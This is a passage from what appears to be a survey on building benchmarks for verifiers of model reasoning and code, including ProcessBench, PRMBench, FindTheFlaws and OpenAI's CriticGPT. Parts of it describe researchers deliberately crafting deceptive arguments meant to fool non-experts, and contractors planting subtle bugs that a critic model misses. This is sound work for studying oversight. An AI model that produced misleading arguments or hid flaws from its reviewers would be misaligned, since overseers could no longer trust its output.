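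Harsher tests also reject some correct solutions. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* audited AtCoder and discarded 1,094 apparent bugs because they were triggered only by inputs that broke the problem's rules.

A builder can check a test suite by running it on programs with known faults. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) did this with sixteen deliberately broken programs, and its suite caught fifteen. The sixteenth wrongly reordered the caller's list, but the relevant test used a list that was already sorted, so nothing changed. This check covers only the faults that somebody thought to write.

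### Finding the first error: ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues took grade-school problems from the GSM8K test set and harder problems, up to competition or olympiad level, from the test sets of MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. They generated the solutions with twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, but used only the eight more accurate models for the two hardest sets.

Some models put a paragraph break after every line, while others pack a whole argument into one paragraph, and experts can't apply one standard to both. Zheng and colleagues removed the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide each solution into steps again, so the step boundaries are no longer the generator's. This reformatting altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and they removed any whose final answer changed, so the errors are still natural.

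The same model then compared each final answer with the reference. Zheng and colleagues sampled 200 right and 200 wrong answers for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three sets, for a total of 3,400.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an examination. They looked for miscalculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect validity, but didn't have to name the type of error. Despite their expertise, they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues showed them the reference solutions and told them to keep checking the model's solution step by step.

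Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and if necessary a fifth joined, until three had given the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed. They also discarded the under 1% of solutions that had a wrong final answer but no error the experts could find. Annotation eliminated about 30% of the solutions, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed particularly hard problems.

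The table gives the share of the kept solutions on which three experts had agreed by the third, fourth or fifth reader.

| Source | Incorrect solutions: third / fourth / fifth (%) | Correct solutions: third / fourth / fifth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7 / 21.3 / 12.1 | 95.9 / 3.6 / 0.5 |
| MATH | 59.4 / 24.4 / 16.2 | 91.9 / 4.7 / 3.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8 / 24.1 / 23.1 | 85.0 / 9.1 / 5.9 |
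| Omni-MATH | 47.8 / 25.6 / 26.6 | 80.1 / 13.7 / 6.2 |

For more than a quarter of the incorrect Omni-MATH solutions, then, two of the five experts disagreed with the benchmark's label. The table also overstates how often the experts agreed, because it leaves out the discarded solutions. The first three experts agreed on 66% of the 3,400 kept solutions, but this falls to roughly 46% when the discarded 30% are included.

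Part of the gap between the two columns comes from the task, because experts who think a solution is flawed can still disagree about which step is wrong, while those who think it is sound can only give one answer.

### Right answers with wrong steps

ProcessBench's main finding concerns the solutions with right final answers.

| Source | Solutions with right answers | Of these, with a process error | Share (%) |
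|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5 |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8 |

Labelling by final answer would have marked all 500 Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers as sound, though 259 of them contain errors. A perfect verifier of reasoning, graded against these labels, would get a balanced F1 of only 65%. It would accept just the 241 sound solutions, for an acceptance rate of 48.2%, and reject all 500 solutions with wrong answers, for a detection rate of 100%. A program that only compares final answers would score 100% on balanced F1.

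The rate of process errors rose with difficulty for every generator, and no generator had a much higher rate than the others. So the trend isn't an artefact of using different generators on the harder sets. The exact figures, however, depend on the discards and on the rule that a missing justification can count as an error.

The olympiad-level figures are for models from 2024. Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempt 79 of the physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (15.6%) contained an error. That rate is well below the olympiad-level figures, but the subject is different and the rule is more lenient, since a plausible claim without proof doesn't count as an error. The comparison therefore can't show whether newer models reason more soundly.

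Only two of these 24 errors broke the solution's argument for its answer. Of the rest, eight were in an exploratory branch or were repaired later, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that didn't affect the requested result. One of the two solutions with a broken argument had to say, among other things, whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but it reasoned that the amplitude decreases, when the frequency actually goes down because the mute adds mass.

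A first-error label doesn't distinguish a solution whose conclusion depends on the error from one that later repairs it. Someone checking whether a proof can be trusted would want to separate the two, perhaps with an extra field for whether the conclusion depends on the error. Yeadon and colleagues chose not to label the step most responsible for the answer because they expected judgements about this to be less reliable.

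Automatic methods don't yet replace experts for this labelling. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an arithmetic check flags errors in 0.6% to 14.3% of the correct answers from the five strongest models, but a response that misstates a rule and still computes the right answer passes any such check. Language models can assess the reasoning, but they grade it too generously when the answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) asked models to grade solutions with correct answers and invalid reasoning. Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of them, GPT-5 to 48.4% and o1 to 74.8%. When the answer was also wrong, no model gave full marks to more than 2.6% of solutions.

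### Steps after the first error

Suppose a model has to work out 3 × 14 + 5 and writes four steps.

- Step 1: 3 × 14 = 52.
- Step 2: 52 + 5 = 57.
- Step 3: Checking, 14 + 14 + 14 = 42, so step 1 was wrong.
- Step 4: 42 + 5 = 47.

Step 1 is wrong and the final answer is right. Step 2 is harder to label because its addition is valid but starts from a wrong number. Under a convention examiners call "error carried forward", a student who makes one mistake and then works correctly from the wrong value loses marks only for the mistake, so step 2 would be labelled correct.

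Hard2Verify rejects the convention, as its strict grading requires. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) avoids the choice by labelling step 2 an "accumulation error", a separate category for steps that are valid in isolation but have a false premise. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, uses an intermediate rule. A later step can still count as correct if it only restates the current position, but it is incorrect if it uses the earlier mistake to reach a new conclusion. In that case, it is given the same error type as the original mistake where possible.

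Steps 3 and 4 raise a separate problem, because reasoning models often correct themselves. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) marks a step as incorrect if it builds on a mistake and as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. Hard2Verify's prompt to verifiers is less clear, because it defines a step as incorrect if it is inconsistent with any earlier step. Read literally, that would penalise the correction in step 3. This probably matters little for finished proofs, which seldom contain corrections, but it would matter for a model's working notes.

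Other builders cut each solution off after its first incorrect step, as *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) does in its dataset. This removes the ambiguity but reveals the error's location, since any error must be in the last step. Part of PRM800K's test data ends the same way, which is why so little of it was usable for locating errors.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Steps 3 and 4 |
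|---|---|---|---|
| Label the first error only | incorrect | no label | no label |
| Allow error carried forward | incorrect | correct | correct |
| Reject error carried forward, credit repairs | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| Cut at the first error | incorrect | removed | removed |

The rule can change a verifier's score a great deal. Suppose a ten-step solution has its first error in step 4, every later step depends on that error, and a verifier flags only step 4. If the builder allows error carried forward, the solution has one incorrect step and the verifier has found it. If not, steps 4 to 10 are all incorrect and the verifier has found one of the seven, or 14%.

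Grading every step gives more information than a first-error label, including whether a verifier can follow the consequences of a mistake, but it requires more rules. Some errors have no obvious location under any rule, such as when a proof omits a case. Pandit and colleagues gave their annotators separate instructions for such omissions and for phrases like "by a similar argument", where annotators had to confirm that the argument carries over. After the first annotation, each solution went through three rounds of review. *ProJudge* (2025), another benchmark with labels on every step, had people annotate a random subset twice and sent back contradictory labels, such as an error type on a step marked correct.

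### How precisely experts can locate an error

Yeadon and colleagues separately measured agreement on the answer, the existence of an error and its location. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all of them through a structured debate. For the solutions labelled by both groups, the physicists and models agreed on whether the final answer was right 95.6% of the time, and on whether there was an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% if steps were picked at random. Human annotators also disagreed with each other. In a pilot with six of them, pairs agreed on the exact step 43.4% of the time.

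Some of these disagreements have no single right answer. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports many ProcessBench-style cases in which either of two neighbouring steps could reasonably count as the error. In one, a solution identifies a pattern of remainders in step 3 and applies it in step 4, and the mistake spans both steps.

Accepting a verdict within one step of the label raised agreement in the pilot to 64.3%, but it also makes a verdict more likely to be accepted by chance. When Yeadon and colleagues relaxed the rule for the verifiers they tested, the average score rose by 11.1 percentage points, while the score expected from random placement rose by 13.6. A builder who allows this tolerance should therefore report the chance score next to the result.

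### Showing labellers the reference

Zheng and colleagues had a good reason to show their annotators the reference solutions, but a reader who knows the answer is right may check the steps less carefully. Nobody tested this on the ProcessBench annotators, but Yeadon and colleagues tested it on language models, which is relevant wherever models do the labelling.

Eight models judged the physics solutions with and without the reference answer. When a solution's answer was wrong, having the reference raised the share of errors they caught by 29.9 percentage points. When the answer was right but the solution contained an error, the share fell by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0), so there is no sign that the reference helped, and it may have done some harm.

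In a second experiment, seven of the models judged 82 solutions with wrong answers, but the prompt presented each solution's wrong answer as correct. The models flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when the prompt gave the correct answer. When the prompt instead presented a wrong answer as correct for a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 percentage points, and in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases the model placed the error at a step in the middle of the reasoning, even though the reasoning was sound.

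If human experts have even a mild bias of this kind, ProcessBench undercounts process errors in solutions with right answers. Yeadon and colleagues raise the same concern about their own labels, since their labellers also had the reference. A benchmark builder could measure the effect by having a second group of experts label a sample without the reference. This would be slow on olympiad problems and would bring back the hesitation that led Zheng and colleagues to provide references.

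### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a verifier's verdicts are truly right with probability a, and a share e of the labels are wrong. The benchmark counts a verdict as right when it matches the label. With only two possible verdicts, this happens when both are right or both are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect verifier scores 95%, and a verifier that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. The second term covers cases where the verifier and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. With a label error rate of e, differences between verifiers are multiplied by 1 − 2e, so a true gap of 5 points becomes 4.5, but on average the order stays the same. If the task is to name the step where a solution goes wrong, the second term is close to zero, because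 a wrong verdict and a wrong label will usually name different steps.

Real label errors are rarely unrelated to the verifier's mistakes. An ambiguous step or a plausible false claim can mislead both. Let s be the share of items on which the verifier and the label are both wrong. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which gives:

measured accuracy = a − e + 2s

If the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, s is 0.25% in the example, and the formula gives 90.5% again. If the verifier shares half of the label errors, s is 2.5% and the measured accuracy equals the true 95%. More overlap inflates the score. At s = 4% the verifier scores 98%, which would beat the 92.3% scored by a verifier with 97% true accuracy and unrelated mistakes.

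Overlap is most likely when the same model, or a closely related one, helps produce the labels and then takes the test. Yeadon and colleagues excluded GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from their test for this reason. They had also accidentally consulted Claude Fable 5 on about three disputed solutions before testing it, but their main conclusion didn't change when they left it out. Pandit and colleagues let their annotators use language models as aids, so some shared errors are possible even though people made the decisions.

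Test suites can share errors with the programs they check. Ma and colleagues found that models' programs easily passed tests written by the same models but did much worse on AtCoder's official tests. Combining random tests from two different models often gave a better suite than using either model's tests alone, which suggests that the models miss different errors.

A builder can estimate the overlap by having new experts relabel a random sample without seeing the old labels or the verifier's verdicts. Suppose they relabel 200 solutions and find 10 wrong labels, 8 of which the verifier had agreed with. Then e is 5% and s is 4%, so a measured accuracy of 98% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 98 + 5 − 2 × 4 = 95%. Ten wrong labels are too few for a precise correction, but enough to show that the verifier and the labellers tend to make the same mistakes.

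## Writing errors on purpose

Finding natural errors is slow when the generator rarely makes them, and labelling them takes even longer. A builder can avoid much of this work by putting a mistake into a correct solution. The builder then knows which step is wrong and why, so labelling it takes almost no extra work. If a generator makes a certain kind of error once in 1,000 solutions, collecting 50 natural examples takes about 50,000 solutions, and somebody has to find the 50 among them. Writing 50 examples takes 50 correct solutions and 50 edits. Severe errors are just as easy to write, and so are arguments meant to mislead, which a model trying to solve the problem may never produce.

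Editing also produces pairs of solutions that differ mainly in the mistake. If a verifier accepts the original and rejects the edited version, the solution's subject and style are unlikely to explain the difference.

### Editing a correct solution

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, started from correct step-by-step solutions in PRM800K. They gave GPT-4o the problem, the answer, the solution and a description of one type of error to introduce. GPT-4o could change steps, add steps or alter the problem. It returned the new solution with a list of the wrong steps and an explanation, and a filter removed outputs with the wrong structure. The finished benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 labelled steps. (In 165 of the items the solutions are correct, to test whether a verifier accepts different routes to the same answer.)

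Five volunteers checked 10% of the items. They judged whether a solver might plausibly produce the altered solution, and whether it was wrong in the intended way. Just over 92% passed. If the unchecked items are similar, almost 500 items in the benchmark have an edit that is implausible, harmless or of the wrong type.

The builder chooses the type of each error and can therefore break down the detection rate by type. The table shows the share of wrong steps that each of two verifiers flagged, for five of the eight types.

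| Type of written error | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 5.4 | 70.4 |
| Circular reasoning | 22.8 | 66.2 |
| False claim made with confidence | 64.1 | 56.5 |
| Missing condition | 24.1 | 34.7 |
| Subtly altered statement | 44.3 | 39.3 |

The first row shouldn't count towards a detection rate, since Song and colleagues say that redundant steps do not affect correctness, so a verifier can rightly ignore them. GPT-4o's prompt asked for a separate redundancy score, which probably explains much of its lead on that row, and GPT-4o flagged about a third of the sound steps in the same items. The rows for false claims and missing conditions are more informative. The PRM caught well over half of the confident false claims but only a quarter of the missing conditions, a weakness that a pooled rate would hide. GPT-4o's figures need more caution because GPT-4o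 wrote the errors.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on a smaller scale and checked every item. It is a group of five datasets for testing ways to supervise models on difficult problems. One of them, Modified TheoremQA, began with 187 questions from mathematics, science and finance that had solutions by experts. Recchia and colleagues numbered the sentences of each solution as steps, then had a GPT-4 model write a corrupted version and describe the error, its location and the resulting wrong answer.

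They reviewed these by hand, correcting some items and discarding others. Some original solutions were already wrong or too brief to verify, and in other cases the model had not introduced a reasonable error. This left 95 questions, about half the original number. Each has a correct solution and a corrupted one, though four of the corrupted solutions still reach the right answer.

### Arguing for a wrong answer

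Changing one step is a poor way to imitate a solution that is persuasive from start to finish. For GPQA Diamond Plus, another of their datasets, Recchia and colleagues wanted misleading arguments. They used 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written to be hard to answer with a search engine. A GPT-4 model drafted an argument for a wrong option, and an expert then tried to make the draft more deceptive. Of the 20 experts, 17 had a doctorate in a relevant field.

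The experts were told to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet and check the calculations. The argument also had to contain a clear first error that other experts would agree on. The experts modified 165 of the drafts and accepted 33 unchanged, so the model could rarely write such an argument alone. In 19 cases Recchia and colleagues changed the answer options, most often because the expert couldn't make a good deceptive argument for any of the existing ones, so those items no longer test the original problem. OpenAI had earlier paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code for a similar purpose.

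Verifiers rejected these arguments more easily than one might expect. OpenAI's o3-mini rejected 95.8% of them, but it also rejected 44.5% of the correct solutions. It named the same error as the expert in only 61.8% of the flawed solutions, so it often rejected a misleading argument without finding the planted error. It may have worked out its own answer and rejected solutions that disagreed with it, as verifiers did in Zhou and colleagues' case studies.

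The location of the error was also less certain than one would expect for an error written on purpose. Recchia and colleagues gave a model the correct and flawed solutions side by side, labelled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. Its answer matched the expert's for 73.8% of the GPQA arguments and 92.6% of the TheoremQA edits. An expert who rewrites a whole argument knows where they meant the deception to begin, but another reader may reasonably place it elsewhere.

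### Breaking working programs

One advantage of writing errors into programs is that a computer can confirm them. For Python650, Recchia and colleagues took competition problems with test cases and had GPT-4 introduce a subtle bug into a solution. They kept only programs that failed a test, then chose 325 that GPT-4 had judged correct when asked to look for bugs, which makes the set unusually hard for GPT-4. The other half of the dataset consists of correct programs that people wrote for 325 different problems.

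Two programmers then assessed each program. Anyone who called a program incorrect had to supply an input on which it failed. In 32 cases the programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label, and a computer science lecturer decided. Two problems were unusable because the output depended on the Python interpreter, which left 648.

A failed test shows that a program is wrong but not what is wrong with it. Recchia and colleagues had no verified description of each bug, so on this set they could test only whether a verifier gave the right verdict. Storing the difference between the working and broken programs would at least record where the bug was, if the model changed nothing else.

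### Asking for partly wrong programs

A builder can also ask a model to write a bad solution from scratch. Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scoring Verifiers* to test how well verifiers rank programs of different quality. They gave GPT-4o two prompts, one for a correct program and one for a wholly or partly incorrect one, and repeated them with different sampling settings. They scored each program by the share of the existing tests it passed. Among programs with the same score, they kept the fastest. They also removed programs that failed completely for trivial reasons such as a syntax error.

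The aim was to keep programs with evenly spaced scores. With k programs per problem and a lowest available score of m, the target scores are:

target for program i = 1 − i(1 − m)/(k − 1), for i = 0, 1, ..., k − 1

With five programs and m = 0, the targets are 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. The reference solution always fills the top place, and for each remaining target the method picks the unused program with the nearest score. (The paper's formula divides by k instead of k − 1, which would give 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, but the paper's worked example uses the spacing given here.) For some problems, GPT-4o never produced enough programs with different scores, so Ficek and colleagues wrote 25 programs by hand.

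Distinguishing finely between solutions requires many tests. HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, averages 9.6 tests per problem, while its extended version averages 764. Ficek and colleagues could find five different scores for every problem only with the extended version.

The best verifier, o3-mini writing ten tests of its own per problem, ranked the reference solution first for 88.2% of the problems in the extended HumanEval set and 79.9% in a similar set based on MBPP. The evenly spaced pass rates make the task easier than it might be in practice, because the best incorrect program usually passes only about three quarters of the tests. A program that fails only on one unusual input might pass 99%, and the selection method would seldom choose it if a program nearer 75% was available. A builder who cares about such near misses should add a target close to 100%.

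The first prompt produces natural errors, and the second produces mostly written errors. Later users can separate the two only if the builder records which prompt each program came from.

### Altering what an agent leaves behind

The verifier of an agent that operates a computer may have to judge from screenshots, rather than a written solution, whether the task is done. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, built over 6,000 computer tasks, with a language model as the verifier. To test the verifier, they took runs that people had confirmed as successful and altered the result in two ways. Some changes made the result narrowly miss the goal, for example by saving a file under an almost correct name or in a similar-looking folder. Others were harmless, such as a resized window or an extra browser tab.

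The verifier rejected 88% of the near misses and accepted 94% of the harmless changes. The harmless changes are a useful control because, without them, a verifier could score well by rejecting anything that looked altered. The same control would work for text. If a model rewrites solutions to insert errors, the builder can also have it rewrite solutions while keeping them correct, so that a verifier can't infer the label from the model's style.

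Xie and colleagues also compared the verifier's verdicts with people's on 100 ordinary runs and found that they matched 88% of the time. Every benchmark of written errors ought to include a check like this on unaltered runs. The result doesn't show that near misses are as hard as natural failures, because the 88% combines accepting correct runs with detecting failed ones.

### Two sets without edits

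The remaining datasets in *FindTheFlaws* use unaltered model output. For Adversarial MedQA, a GPT-4 model answered 319 medical questions and explained its reasoning. Recchia and colleagues chose the questions so that 80% of the model's answers were wrong. Two clinicians assessed every response, spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, which is the work that writing errors on purpose is supposed to save.

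CELS covers contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with formal grammar. Two models each argued for both possible answers to 113 questions, which gave 452 arguments, and at least two experts reviewed every sentence. Nobody edited the arguments, but the models were prompted to defend the worse answer in half of them. Mistakes in that half are closer to the misleading explanations in GPQA Diamond Plus than to natural errors.

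The table compares the datasets that label whole solutions. Each cell gives the acceptance rate followed by the detection rate.

| Dataset | Source of the errors | o3-mini (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | model edits, reviewed by hand | 76.8 / 98.9 | 71.1 / 82.2 | 65.3 / 85.3 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | model drafts, mostly revised by experts | 55.5 / 95.8 | 65.9 / 74.9 | 54.2 / 68.1 |
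| Python650 | bugs inserted by a model | 96.5 / 97.8 | 82.5 / 57.9 | 70.9 / 64.4 |
| Adversarial MedQA | natural errors | 100.0 / 78.1 | 98.4 / 47.8 | 100.0 / 23.8 |

All three verifiers had their lowest detection rate on the natural errors. But the subject also changes from row to row, and Recchia and colleagues picked the medical questions for their difficulty, so these rates don't show that written errors are easier to detect. Llama 3.3 may be worse at medicine than at mathematics. The verifiers are also fairly old, though the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* found Claude Opus 4 only slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the TheoremQA, GPQA and medical sets.

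### The contradiction left by an edit

Suppose the problem is to find how long it takes eight people to all shake hands with one another, if each handshake takes three seconds and only one happens at a time. A builder changes the first step of a correct solution so that it counts every pair twice.

| Step | Original | First step changed | Later steps regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs | There are 8 × 7 = 56 pairs | There are 8 × 7 = 56 pairs |
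| 2 | 28 × 3 = 84 seconds | 28 × 3 = 84 seconds | 56 × 3 = 168 seconds |
| 3 | 1 minute 24 seconds | 1 minute 24 seconds | 2 minutes 48 seconds |

In the middle version, step 1 ends with 56 but step 2 uses 28. A verifier can reject the solution because the numbers don't match, even if it can't count pairs. In the last version the numbers match, so the verifier has to recognize that the handshake between Ann and Bob is the same as the one between Bob and Ann.

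Several of the examples in Song and colleagues' paper have traces like this. One solution correctly converts 1,000,000 lire to $1,250, and then an added step gives 12,500 for the same multiplication. Another edit introduces its false substitution with the word "Incorrectly". In a third, GPT-4o inserted steps using the wrong trigonometric formula, kept the original final value of 1/8, and ended by remarking that the mistake had not changed the result, which a solver unaware of the mistake would not have written.

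Some edits avoid this problem. In another version of the currency example, GPT-4o added a 10% transaction fee and carried it through to a new answer of $1,375. The steps are consistent with one another, and a verifier can find the error only by noticing that the question doesn't mention a fee.

Some steps after an error in *PRMBench* may still use the original values, but it is hard to tell how many. In the category for claims that contradict established facts, solutions have 13.8 steps on average, of which 2.8 are labelled wrong, and the first wrong step is on average step 8. About four of the roughly six steps after the first error therefore count as correct. Some of these may not depend on the error, and others may be valid calculations from a wrong value, which GPT-4o didn't list as errors. The rest could still use the original values.

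Such traces can make a benchmark rank verifiers in the wrong order. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's edited solutions contain an old value that contradicts the edit. Verifier A follows the mathematics but never compares numbers between steps, and it detects 50% of all errors. Verifier B detects only 40% of errors by following the mathematics, but it also notices contradictions and detects 90% of the solutions that contain one. Its overall rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%, so it ranks above A, even though A detects more of the errors in solutions without contradictions (50% against 40%). B's skill has some value because weak generators do contradict themselves, but it will help less with the consistent mistakes of strong generators.

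Programs are less prone to this because running one recalculates everything that depends on the changed line. A comment that describes the original behaviour can still reveal the bug. With agents, the risk depends on what the verifier sees. If a builder renames the saved file but keeps the earlier screenshots, those screenshots may show the agent typing the correct name.

### Regenerating the later steps

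The remedy is to keep the solution up to and including the changed step, delete the rest, and have a model continue from there. In their published prompt, Song and colleagues ask GPT-4o to return a complete altered solution. The model could therefore update the later steps, but the prompt includes no instruction to do so.

Generating the new steps takes little work compared with checking them. They need checking because the labels on the original steps no longer apply and the model may make new mistakes. In *PRMBench*, the average solution has 13.4 steps and the average first error is at step 7.8, which leaves about 5.6 steps to regenerate. Over the 6,051 items with written errors, that is roughly 34,000 steps. At one minute per step, a person would need about 565 hours to check them.

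A builder who labels only the first error can avoid most of this, since new mistakes in later steps don't change the label. A person or program still has to check that the continuation uses the wrong value rather than correcting it. A capable model may well notice that 56 is wrong and go back to 28. If it does this 40% of the time, the builder needs 1,000 edits to get 600 usable solutions.

Discarding the repaired solutions also changes the mix of errors, leaving only those the continuing model did not detect. A weaker model would make fewer repairs, but the second half of the solution might then read differently from the first and give verifiers another clue. Telling the model not to correct anything avoids both problems, but its output may mention the error or read less naturally. Whichever method the builder chooses, it helps to compare a sample of the results with unedited solutions before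 labelling the rest.

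## Testing whether written errors resemble natural ones

Written errors are a fair substitute for natural ones if they lead to the same conclusions about a verifier. They can lead to different conclusions if the writer chose different kinds of mistake, or if planted mistakes are easier or harder to notice than natural ones of the same kind. Researchers who compared artificial and real errors in software, news summaries and arithmetic often found differences, and the planted errors were sometimes harder to detect.

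### OpenAI's two sets of bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. The models are long out of date, but the comparison between written and natural errors is still useful because the same critics were tested on both.

For the written set, contractors edited Python code from ChatGPT to add subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to run a critic on the edited code three times and confirm that it missed the bug at least once. This rule mainly keeps out the easiest bugs. If a critic catches a bug with probability c on each attempt, the bug qualifies with probability 1 − c³, which is 87.5% when c is 50% and 27% when c is 90%. OpenAI didn't enforce the rule strictly, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs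 noticeably harder for them and for critics to find.

The natural set consists of unedited ChatGPT answers to programming tasks. Each had received a low score from a rater who pointed out a clear problem.

On the written set, ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. On the natural set, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' only 62.8% of the time.

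The contractors were also better at finding natural bugs than written ones, so the smaller lead doesn't show that CriticGPT was worse at finding natural bugs. An appendix compares the two sets directly. The contractors' critiques of the natural bugs were more often comprehensive, meaning they left out no clear and severe problem. Raters judged the written bugs to be more severe.

The choice of set may also have affected which critic looked better. The full CriticGPT, which searches many candidate critiques for a good one, beat ChatGPT on both sets. Without the search, CriticGPT still missed far fewer written bugs than ChatGPT, but its critiques of the natural bugs could be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the written bugs. They also point to its more cautious critiques and smaller training budget.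 Catching one known bug and being comprehensive are different measures, so these results don't clearly show that the ranking reversed. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on written bugs, so the choice of set may matter less for other verifiers.

McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces, but accuracy rose smoothly with model size. Because these classifiers had to separate good code from bad, a large model could succeed simply by finding the bug. The test therefore can't show whether the written bugs resemble natural ones.

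### A natural set can be selected too

OpenAI's natural set doesn't represent all of ChatGPT's bugs either. Each bug had to be obvious enough for a rater to notice and describe, which helps explain why other contractors later found them easy.

Raters can miss a lot. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique in hand, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater checked "flawless" answers without critiques, this happened only 6% of the time. (The two figures cover different answers, because the 24% counts only those in which CriticGPT had reported something.)

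Some natural bugs are very hard to find. In a separate experiment, McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions to difficult competition problems and identified the failures with tests instead of raters. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program from a pair without running either. Critiques from an early critic did not help them significantly.

Suppose 60 of a model's 100 bugs are obvious and 40 are subtle, and raters notice 90% of the obvious bugs and 20% of the subtle ones. A set built from the bugs they notice has 54 obvious bugs and 8 subtle ones, so the subtle share falls from 40% to 13%. A critic that catches 90% of obvious bugs and 40% of subtle ones would catch 70% of all 100 bugs, but 84% of the bugs in this set. On a set of written bugs, half obvious and half subtle, it would catch 65%, which is closer to the true rate of 70%.

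A builder can reduce this problem by finding natural errors without relying on a reader happening to spot them, such as by running thorough tests on programs or having experts grade every step in a random sample of proofs.

### Artificial faults in software

Software engineers faced the same question long before language models. They often evaluate a test suite on mutants, which are working programs with one small change, such as a plus sign replaced with a minus sign. Andrews (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Nearly two decades later, the errors written by OpenAI's contractors also seemed harder to detect than natural ones.

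Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) ran a larger comparison in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 230,000 mutants and 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. A real fault is "coupled" to a set of mutants if a test that catches the mutants also catches the fault. They found that 73% of the real faults were coupled to mutants. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger rules for making mutants, and the remaining 17% could not be coupled to mutants even with such rules.

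Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults. Running more of a program's code helps a suite catch both, but the correlation remained when Just and colleagues controlled for the amount of code each suite ran.

Their result supports using mutants to compare test suites, but mutants made by the usual rules fail to represent about a quarter of the real faults. The real faults were also a selected group. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 candidate bug fixes and kept 357 for which a test reproduced the fault and they could separate the fix from other changes. Because they started with bug fixes, they could not include faults that no developer had noticed. People made these faults in large software projects, so there's little reason to expect the same 73% for errors by language models.

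### Factual errors in summaries

A model that summarizes a news article may include claims that the article doesn't support. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) tested two ways of writing such errors. One edits a correct summary by rule, such as by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or adding "not". The other takes the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, on the assumption that it is more likely to contain a mistake than the best output.

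The researchers first sorted the written and real errors by type. The real errors differed between two collections of articles. In XSum, where each summary is a single, heavily reworded sentence, 60% of the errors added information that wasn't in the article. In CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries stay closer to the original wording, models mostly garbled information from the article, often while shortening or merging sentences. The written errors didn't match the mix of error types in either collection.

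Goyal and Durrett then trained detectors. On CNN/Daily Mail, detectors trained on written errors scored over 90% on new examples written in the same way. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the best detector of each kind on summaries by real models, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail (%) | XSum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors written by rules | 76.7 | 53.6 |
| Errors from low-ranked paraphrases | 72.1 | 54.2 |
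| 2,000 XSum summaries with human labels | 55.9 | 78.7 |

Training on written errors barely helped detectors find real errors in XSum. But detectors trained on real XSum errors did little better than chance on CNN/Daily Mail, so natural errors from one source can also be a poor substitute for those from another.

Scores on written errors were also little help in choosing between versions of a detector. During training, the score on new written errors stayed constant while the score on real errors fluctuated widely.

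These detectors were trained on written errors and may have relied on signs of editing that real summaries lack. A verifier without this training might show a smaller gap between the two kinds of error.

### Bugs by people and bugs by models

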